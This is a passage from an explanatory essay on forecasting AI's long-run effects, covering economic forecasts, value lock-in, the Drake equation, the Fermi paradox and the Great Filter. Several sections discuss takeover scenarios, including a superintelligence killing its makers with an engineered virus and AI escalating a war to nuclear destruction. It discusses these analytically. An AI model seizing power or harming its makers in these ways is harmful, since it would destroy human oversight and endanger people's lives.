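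- Progress continues, as Moore's law did for five decades, and AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did after 2000, and AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but doesn't say how likely each is. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". GO-Science describes them as tools for testing policies, not predictions. Scenario writers deliberately choose futures that differ from one another, so the range of their scenarios is poor evidence of how uncertain the future is.

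A newer study by economists at Anthropic (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) models how AI capability affects the economy in three scenarios up to 2030. In the model, AI automates a growing share of mental work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's mental work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the scenarios diverge most sharply towards 2030, though Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on.

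The best test of the widening argument is to ask the same people for forecasts with and without rapid progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters, and participants spent eight hours on the survey on average. They gave a middle estimate for each quantity. For some quantities they also gave a low estimate, with a 10 per cent chance that the true figure would be lower, and a high estimate, with a 10 per cent chance that it would be higher. They then repeated the exercise assuming that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average.

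The table shows the economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues pooled them into one distribution to include both the disagreement between economists and each economist's uncertainty.

| Forecast for the United States | Overall, 10 to 90% range | Assuming rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 0.7 to 4.6% | 1.2 to 6.4% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 56.9 to 65.2% | 53.1 to 64.4% |

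Both ranges became a little over a third wider, even though learning which scenario has come true would normally make a forecast more precise. They widened because the economists knew less about how an economy with such AI would behave. In the rapid-progress scenario, the range for the share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 was about 20 percentage points wide.

Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, which is far from explosive. The AI experts' median was 5.3 per cent. Karger and colleagues counted any growth forecast above 10 per cent as 10 per cent, so the pooled ranges leave out the most extreme answers. Participants disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, unlike the two imaginary forecasters considered earlier, who would agree once they knew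 whether AI had automated research.

Growth figures are little help in judging whether the future will be good or bad. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers on this question. In an early round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median probability that human-level AI would have an "extremely good" long-run result was 20 per cent, and the median for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. The same researchers gave a median probability of 20 per cent to explosive technological improvement within two years of human-level AI. Most of them were therefore thinking mainly of worlds without a rapid takeoff, so their answers don't show how they thought speed would affect the range of outcomes.

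Individual researchers take both extremes seriously. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Researchers were randomly assigned one of three questions about human extinction, to check whether wording mattered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent, so it is less likely that one oddly worded question produced the result. However, researchers who build AI have no record of predicting its effects on humanity.

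### How a takeoff could close off futures

Extinction is the clearest case of narrowing, because it rules out every future with people in it. A takeoff could also narrow the future without causing extinction, by making some feature of the world almost impossible to change, which is called lock-in.

Governments have tried to make their rule permanent, but rulers die, their successors want other things, soldiers refuse orders and foreign armies invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do all human mental work could remove these obstacles. An institution run by such AI could store a detailed description of its values and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The AI would not age, and the institution could check new AI systems against the original description. If the institution had no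 rival on Earth, nobody could overthrow it by force.

Error correction makes such long periods conceivable. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted each year, and the institution repairs the copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, the vote would go wrong about three times in a million years. With nine, it would go wrong about once in 8 trillion years. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. It also covers only storage, and people can disagree about how to interpret a perfectly preserved text, as courts do with constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose preserving AI minds that understood the original intention and could judge new cases.

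They claim only that lock-in would be technically feasible. Someone would still have to gain enough power, want to use it this way, and know how to give AI the values they intended. Without that knowledge, they might lock in other values by mistake.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, forcing people to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as who controls the most powerful AI and what rights digital minds have. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years. They thought people could not leave all such decisions to more capable AI, because some would have to be made before that AI existed.

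A magnified early lead could produce a single dominant power, which is the most direct route to lock-in. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over how AI developed. The magnification of early leads could therefore make the winner impossible to replace as well as hard to predict.

If no single power wins, competition could narrow the range of possible futures without anyone choosing the result. Suppose two groups start out equal, but one reinvests more and grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. After a century, the faster group is about 105 times larger and holds 99 per cent of their combined wealth. If both grew ten times as fast, the same change would take about a decade. A long competition of this kind favours whoever expands most, whatever else they value.

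But this narrows behaviour more than goals. Shulman pointed out in 2012 that a group with almost any long-term aim could expand first and pursue the aim later, losing little by the delay. Two groups could look identical for centuries and then use what they had gained in completely different ways. Laws or treaties could also stop the fastest-growing group from taking everything.

Physical limits could have a similar effect on technology. If all civilisations that keep advancing approach the same limits on energy and computing, their machines may end up much alike, even if they took very different routes. The limits would not determine how civilisations used those machines, so knowing the limits would only help someone forecast what will be possible.

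### Uncertainty before and variety afterwards

A forecaster can be very unsure which future is coming even if every possible future is uniform. Suppose one organisation will take control of the world and permanently impose one of a thousand equally likely ideologies. Before the takeover, the forecaster has about 10 bits of uncertainty about which ideology it will be. The takeover removes that uncertainty and leaves the world with only one ideology.

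By contrast, a world of thousands of independent communities would contain far more variety, but much of it might be predictable, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. A more varied world can therefore be easier to predict.

The widening and narrowing arguments are mostly compatible. Magnified leads and uncorrected mistakes make it harder to predict which future will come about, while lock-in and competition reduce what can change later. Either a rapid or a slow takeoff could have both effects, though a slow one would give rivals more time to catch up and everyone more time to object.

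Lock-in also counts against the strong event horizon claim, because it could make the distant future easier to predict. Nobody today can say what people will value in a thousand years, but an observer who knew which values an institution had permanently fixed could say a good deal about what it would be trying to achieve in a million. People living before the takeoff would not know which values were going to win, so lock-in would do little to help them predict the future. Lock-in could also be partial: an institution that permanently prevented war and slavery but otherwise left people alone would allow enormous variety, and the future under it would be hard to predict in detail.

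### The view that AI is a normal technology

All these arguments assume that a rapid takeoff would quickly change the world outside AI laboratories. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way their staff worked, which took about forty years.

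On this view, the range of futures stays about as wide as before. Wynne and Derr point out that American output per person grew at about the same average rate through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of computers. AI might not even raise the growth rate permanently. Fortune (2025) describes a paper by Federal Reserve economists who compare AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but once everyone had it, growth returned to its previous rate. An invention that added half a percentage point to growth for ten years and then stopped would leave the economy permanently about 5 per cent larger.

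The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave this reason more often than any other for expecting modest growth despite rapid progress in AI. Some direct evidence also supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI that matches doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and changes to clinical practice. But software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, and experts disagree about whether other sectors will follow as quickly.

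Software development matters more than most sectors here, because an intelligence explosion would need AI to spread through only a few companies that already use it heavily. Hospitals and factories could keep working much as before while AI research accelerated, and the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow the effects without preventing the explosion. They partly answer this by arguing that AI must also learn from use in the world, which limits how far a laboratory can get on its own. Slow adoption would then hold back AI capability as well as its effects. If they are wrong, the economy could look normal until shortly before it changed, and forecasters would get no warning from the historical growth rate.

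## What do the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox say about the fate of civilisations?

All the forecasts considered so far draw on the history of one technological civilisation. If there have been others, some may already have gone through what lies ahead of us, and their fate would be evidence about our future. Astronomers have found no trace of any, which may be because civilisations seldom last or because they seldom begin. Scientists know so little about how life starts that the lack of traces is only weak evidence that civilisations like ours are doomed.

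### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 to organise discussion at a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that astronomers could detect now:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of stars that have planets.
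- ne is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars.
- fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, for example by using radio.
- L is the average number of years for which they stay detectable.

The first six factors multiplied together give the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. Multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time, just as a university's yearly intake multiplied by the length of the course gives its number of students.

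Suppose ten stars form each year, all of them have planets, and there is one habitable planet for every two stars. Suppose also that one in five planets with life produces an intelligent species, and that every such species becomes detectable. If life begins on every habitable planet, one new civilisation appears each year. The table shows N for this case and for two cases in which life is rarer.

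| L | Life on every habitable planet | Life on 1 in 10,000 | Life on 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million years | 1 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion years | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 |

The other factors mostly describe how a planet reaches our stage, while L describes what happens afterwards, so forecasting the fate of civilisations like ours means estimating L. Astronomers can measure how fast stars form and how many have planets, but nobody has observed how long a technological civilisation lasts. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a range for L from 50 years to as much as 10 billion. It argues that fl is far less certain than L, which many writers have treated as the least certain factor.

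Even an exact value of L would not tell people how long they are likely to survive. L measures how long civilisations stay detectable, and a civilisation that replaced its radio transmitters with cables might become undetectable while it prospered. L is also an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can raise it far above the typical value. If 99 civilisations in 100 stayed detectable for a century and the other for a billion years, L would be about 10 million years.

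### The Fermi paradox

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and roughly 10 billion years old. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) imagined probes that land on a planet, mine it and build copies of themselves to send onwards. They could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. If civilisations are common, at least one has had ample time to come here, yet nobody has found any sign of a visit. This is the Fermi paradox. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) suggests calling it a problem instead, because the expectation that conflicts with the observation may be mistaken.

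*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the lack of visitors from the "Great Silence", SETI's failure to find signals from anywhere else. It notes that most SETI researchers don't find the silence puzzling, because astronomers have searched so little of the sky and so few kinds of signal.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that we may see no other civilisations because none can sustain exponential growth. But settling the galaxy doesn't require rapid growth. Going from one star to 100 billion takes 37 doublings, so a civilisation that doubled once every 10 million years would finish in 370 million years.

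Explanations of this kind also have to hold for almost every civilisation. If a million had arisen and 99 per cent had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain, and any one of them could fill the galaxy if it chose to expand. Bostrom adds that a civilisation that had stayed at home might decide to expand after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to make any difference.

### The Great Filter

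Robin Hanson, who had questioned Vinge about the singularity in 1998, published an argument the same year that turned the paradox into a constraint on probabilities. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space:

1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
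5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Our present stage
9. A "colonization explosion"

None of the roughly 10²¹ stars in the visible universe appears to have produced the ninth step. If each had even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of doing so, ten stars would have done so on average, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 22,000. The combined probability of all the steps must therefore be much smaller. This calculation overstates the evidence, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago, when their stars had had less time to produce anything. Hanson called whatever makes the probability so small the Great Filter. If all nine steps were equally difficult, each would need a chance of about 1 in 200 to bring the combined chance down to 1 in 10²¹, or one step could account for nearly all the difficulty.

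The silence constrains only the combined probability of all the steps, so the easier the steps behind us were, the harder those ahead must be. Suppose one star in a million produces a civilisation at our stage. Then 10¹⁵ civilisations have got this far and none has visibly expanded, which would make our chance of doing so minute. If only one star in 10²¹ produces such a civilisation, we may be the first, and the silence is no reason to doubt our prospects. Hanson concluded that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news.

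A filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. Asteroid impacts are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid them. Bostrom thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster, and he listed nuclear war, engineered microbes and superintelligent AI among the possible disasters. A collapse that lasted a thousand years would not be enough, because survivors could try again. The filter need not kill anyone, though, because we would also see no sign of a civilisation that lived for ever but could not leave its planet.

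Hanson's argument depends on advanced civilisations being visible. He expected them to be visible because life on Earth spreads into every niche it can, competition rewards those who spread fastest, and settlers rearrange the places they settle. These are reasonable extrapolations from one planet, but if advanced technology is usually hard to see from a distance, the sky could look empty even without a filter.

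### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Bostrom applied the argument to Mars. If life began independently on two neighbouring planets, it has probably begun millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin can't be the Great Filter.

Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance that the filter was the origin of life, 20 per cent that it was a later step in our past, and 20 per cent that it lies ahead. Finding microbes that had arisen independently on Mars would practically eliminate the origin of life as a candidate, and the chance that the filter lies ahead would rise to 50 per cent. Animal fossils would be worse news, because if they also eliminated three-quarters of the possible later steps in our past, that chance would rise to 80 per cent.

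In September 2025 NASA announced a possible biosignature, a feature that living things may have produced, in a Martian rock named Cheyava Falls, which the Perseverance rover had drilled in July 2024. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the rock contained organic carbon and small spots that appeared to be rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often produce such minerals when they feed on organic matter in mud, but chemical reactions can also produce them without life. The researchers did not claim to have found life. Laboratories on Earth could test the drilled sample much more thoroughly, but it is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the United States Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to bring it back.

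Even if microbes did make the spots, Bostrom's argument would not yet apply. Impacts throw rocks from Mars to Earth, so life on both planets could have a common origin, and the spots alone are unlikely to show whether it does. The filter could also still be in our past, at any step after simple cells.

### What multiplying best guesses hides

Sandberg and colleagues argue that our failure to detect other civilisations needs no special explanation. People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each of its seven factors, as if they knew the values, so the product looks far more certain than it is.

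They illustrate this with a simplified equation in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is

0.1⁹ = 1 in a billion

A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it contained none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

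Sandberg and colleagues then drew each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiplied them together, and repeated this many times. Including the uncertainty was the only change to the calculation, and the galaxy was now empty in 21.45 per cent of cases.

The expected number of civilisations, averaged over all the draws, is still 100. But this average comes from a minority of draws in which most of the factors are high. The median is only about 9, and the expected number exceeds 100 in 18 per cent of draws. The middle 90 per cent of draws run from about 0.03 to 470. One factor close to zero is enough to leave the galaxy empty, and the other factors cannot make up for it because none can exceed 0.2.

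Forecasts that multiply several uncertain quantities have the same problem. If someone predicts AI progress by multiplying five independent factors, such as spending, computing power per dollar and software efficiency, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. The product will be further off if the errors tend to go in the same direction. The average can also be a poor guide to the typical case, as it was for the wait for an intelligence explosion in Li and colleagues' work.

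Sandberg and colleagues applied their method to the real Drake equation in two ways. The first used published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. They split these estimates into their factors, drew a value for each factor from a randomly chosen author, and multiplied the values together. The mean N was 53 million and the median was 100, yet there was a 30 per cent chance that N was below 1, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10 per cent.

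Sandberg and colleagues also made their own estimates, in which the origin of life mattered most. They treated it as a chemical accident that happens at some rate in some volume of suitable material. Scientists don't know that volume to within 20 powers of ten. The rate is even less certain, because it falls exponentially with the size and complexity of the molecules that had to come together by chance. They represented this uncertainty by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a high rate that works against their conclusion. They calculated a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

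Those figures leave out the failure to find anyone. The table shows how different ways of counting that failure change them.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fl | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 |
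| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million |

The evidence greatly reduces the estimate of how often life begins (fl) but at most halves the estimate of how long civilisations last (L). Reducing L from a million years to ten thousand makes civilisations only 100 times rarer, whereas fl could be so low that the whole universe is empty of other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence is very weak evidence that we are heading for extinction.

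The last row gives less support to that conclusion than it seems to. It uses N divided by L, the rate at which civilisations appear, so L cancels out. In this version of the model, every detectable civilisation goes on to settle the galaxy, so the silence can't be explained by civilisations that failed to do so. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if fc, the fraction that become detectable, were radically uncertain. It could also change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven powers of ten. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would narrow that uncertainty considerably.

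The width of the bell curve is the other weak point, because it rests on a judgement about how much we don't know, not on a measurement. The curve's exact centre matters much less, since the results would barely change even if life began ten billion times more readily than Sandberg and colleagues assumed. A critic would need evidence that very low rates are impossible.

### Were the steps behind us hard?

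Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable. A statistical argument by the physicist Brandon Carter shows why this is weak evidence that life begins easily, although many people take it as a sign that it does.

Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had taken about 5 billion years to appear, roughly half the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. He knew of no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of a star. If intelligent life usually took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer than 10 billion years, it would appear on only a few lucky planets, and generally late in their stars' lives. Carter preferred the second explanation and inferred that intelligent life is rare.

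On his account, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for time T, the chance of completing them all is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling T multiplies the chance by 64.

Hanson explains the timing of the steps with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations. The table gives the average times in the rare cases when the burglar succeeds.

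| Lock | Usual time | Time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, but a successful burglar spends the same time on each. Similarly, everyone who asks how life began lives on a planet where it did begin in time. Life could therefore be extremely unlikely even if it began early on Earth, but an almost immediate start would be harder to explain.

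At first, Carter thought there were only one or two hard steps, because the Sun still has about 5 billion years left. In later models, Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life in only 1 to 2 billion years, which fits a larger number of hard steps. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

Mills and colleagues examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, as the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

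Evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once may have disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. Until they found this second case, biologists long thought the step had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice. Alternatively, the first species to take a step may have prevented others from following, by occupying the available habitats or changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began.

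Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived so late without assuming any improbable steps. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Complex cells and animals need less, but there was probably too little even for them during the first half of Earth's history. Each may have evolved fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

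Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the rise of oxygen might have been unlikely, in which case hard steps would still exist but would be geological. If the early steps were easy, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets, which telescopes could help to check.

They also think their work undermines the Great Filter, but it could instead strengthen the case for it. Hanson's argument starts from the fact that we see no other civilisations. If none of the steps that led to us was hard, many civilisations should have reached our stage, and either they are difficult to see or something stopped them afterwards.

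### Grabby aliens

The hard-steps model implies that most civilisations should appear around small, dim stars in the distant future. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for ten times as long as Earth would have a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Many planets around dim stars always keep the same face towards their star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that, unless such planets are uninhabitable, the model makes it unlikely that we would orbit a yellow star.

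Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculated how early humans appeared compared with other advanced life. If advanced life requires several hard evolutionary steps and planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, more than 99 per cent of it would appear after today. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans would still be among roughly the first tenth.

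Their explanation for why we are early is that new civilisations can arise only before others have filled the universe. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand rapidly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues estimate as follows:

- They take the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
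- They set the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which they start.
- They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none. Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches in the sky, but those that travel at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light does. They conclude that the speed is more than half that of light.

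With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The puzzle disappears if planets around small stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because of strong flares or an early loss of atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that these arguments depend on life having to follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems. The model also depends on hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right that Earth's changing environment set the pace of evolution, the power law may not describe when civilisations appear.

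Another objection is that expansion may not be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without building anything large enough to see from another galaxy. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence against expansion, and astronomers would do better to look for small artefacts, perhaps on the Moon. Hanson and colleagues allow that expansion might cause only subtle changes. They could then no longer infer that it is fast, but astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

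Hanson and colleagues also used the model to calculate how common civilisations that never expand must be for us to have neighbours. With the middle value of 6, there must be more than ten thousand of them for each grabby civilisation before we could expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy up to now. For one to be active there today, there must be more than ten million, assuming each lasts a million years. If the model is right, a radio signal from elsewhere in the galaxy would suggest that fewer than one in ten million civilisations ever expand. We would still not know whether the rest had died out, been unable to leave their planets or chosen to stay.

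## Could a technological singularity be the Great Filter?

A technological singularity could be the Great Filter only if it stopped almost every civilisation that reached it and left nothing behind that spread visibly through space. An AI that killed its makers and then settled the galaxy would not explain why the sky looks empty. Several writers have proposed endings that would explain it, from nuclear war to a deliberate end to growth. The empty sky is strong evidence about such endings only if many civilisations reached that stage before us, and nobody knows whether any did.

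### Garrett's limit of two hundred years

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, put the question to the American intelligence community. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) worked out what the idea would mean for the search for other civilisations. He describes a race between AI and the settlement of other planets. AI can improve quickly because the work is mostly computing. Settlement is slower because it takes a great deal of energy and new materials, and people have to stay alive in harsh places. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet many decades or even centuries away. He expects other civilisations to develop superintelligence first too.

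A civilisation on one planet can lose everything in a single disaster, whereas one on several planets could lose a planet and learn from it. Garrett describes two disasters that AI might cause. Rival groups could let AI make military decisions, and it could escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended, leading to a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

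Garrett reasons that if such a disaster always comes before settlement, civilisations stay detectable for only about 100 to 200 years, which is L in the Drake equation. He multiplies the three factors for stars and planets to get 0.1 a year, and takes an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology. One new civilisation then appears in the galaxy every century, so the number detectable at any time is 0.01 × L, or one to two. Radio surveys would probably miss so few, because large telescopes cover only a tiny patch of sky at once.

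This is consistent with our failure to detect other civilisations, but so are many other assumptions. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the second group of factors. If the true value were one in a billion, the galaxy would probably contain no other detectable civilisation even if each lasted a million years. Garrett's figure for L comes from his expectations about AI, and the lack of detections does little to confirm it.

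The civilisations that came before us are a bigger problem for his argument. If one arose every century, there would have been 50 million over the past 5 billion years. A short L explains why hardly any of them are transmitting now, but not why none sent out machines that outlasted their makers. Garrett himself writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

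### Why a hostile AI would not explain the silence

Katja Grace pointed out in 2010 that an AI that takes over everything within reach is not a filter. Lewis (2015) set out the objection for a general audience in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, arguing that we have neither seen such an AI nor been wiped out by one, so hostile AI cannot be what usually stops civilisations like ours. A filter has to prevent visible expansion, and an AI able to defeat a whole civilisation could probably also build spacecraft.

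The objection applies equally to AI that serves its makers. An astronomer in another galaxy would see much the same thing whether people or the machines that killed them were taking apart the stars. If both kinds of AI are equally likely to expand, an empty sky does not change their relative odds. The objection therefore rules out AI takeover as an explanation for the empty sky, but it does not make a takeover any less likely to happen here.

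*What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?*, a LessWrong discussion, responds to this objection by suggesting that we would not see such an AI coming. An AI that set out from 100,000 light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 1,000 years after the light from its departure. From a billion light years away, the warning would last 10 million years, which is still short by astronomical standards. But this only hides expansions that began recently or very far away. An AI that left another star in our galaxy a million years ago at that speed would have been here for most of that time. Garrett's numbers imply millions of earlier civilisations in our galaxy, so this response does not resolve the objection to his account.

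### Machines that stop or stay at home

Garrett's account avoids the objection because the nuclear war destroys the AI too. The AI must be dangerous enough to help destroy a civilisation but still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips. Every civilisation would then have to destroy itself after its AI became this dangerous but before the AI could survive without people. A rapid takeoff would shorten this period and make the explanation less plausible, unless robots and factories took much longer to develop than software.

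*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter can help explain the Fermi paradox only if it comes before a civilization launches self-replicating probes, since probes already on their way would keep copying themselves after their makers had gone.

*The Great Filter hypothesis* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children. Medicine lets nearly all children survive and contraception lets people have fewer, so the population shrinks while machines take over more of the work. Dougan suggests that these machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop when the last of their owners dies. He expects that conscious machines would colonise the universe, and takes the fact that we don't see this happening as a sign that machines cannot become conscious.

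But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to mine an asteroid and copy itself, any more than a bacterium does to divide. Birth rates would also have to stay low in every group of every civilisation until nobody was left. A small group that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population.

The machines might instead survive but have no motive to spread through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a 2026 article by Popov, who argues that people want to conquer space largely for prestige and that a rational AI would lack this motive. The paper replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge, protect life or study rare living planets would have good reasons to send probes to other stars, though it might do so without building anything we could see.

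Gallow found no general tendency to gather resources among agents with randomly chosen desires, which gives Popov some support. But many AIs could still do so, and one with an open-ended goal could fill a galaxy. Staying at home explains the silence only if almost every AI does it, or if those that leave are hard to see.

### From growing cities to collapsing civilisations

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), Wong and Bartlett propose that growth itself stops civilisations. They start from a 2007 study by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which found that a city's wages, patents and crime grow faster than its population. These quantities are proportional to P^β, where P is the population and β is about 1.2. Doubling a city's population multiplies them by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the amount per person rises by about 15 per cent. The usual explanation is that people in larger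 cities interact with more people.

Bettencourt's group turned this into a growth equation:

dP/dt = (Y₀/E)P^β − (R/E)P

Y₀P^β is the city's supply of resources, R is the amount needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough, supply outgrows maintenance needs and the population P grows hyperbolically, heading to infinity in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources and collapse before then unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new curve with a later singularity. The time before each new singularity is roughly proportional to 1/P^(β−1), so the singularities come closer together as the city grows.

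Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city that follows the same law, and that AI systems dealing directly with one another could raise β further. Eventually, a deadline arrives before the innovation needed to meet it. They call the resulting collapse "asymptotic burnout".

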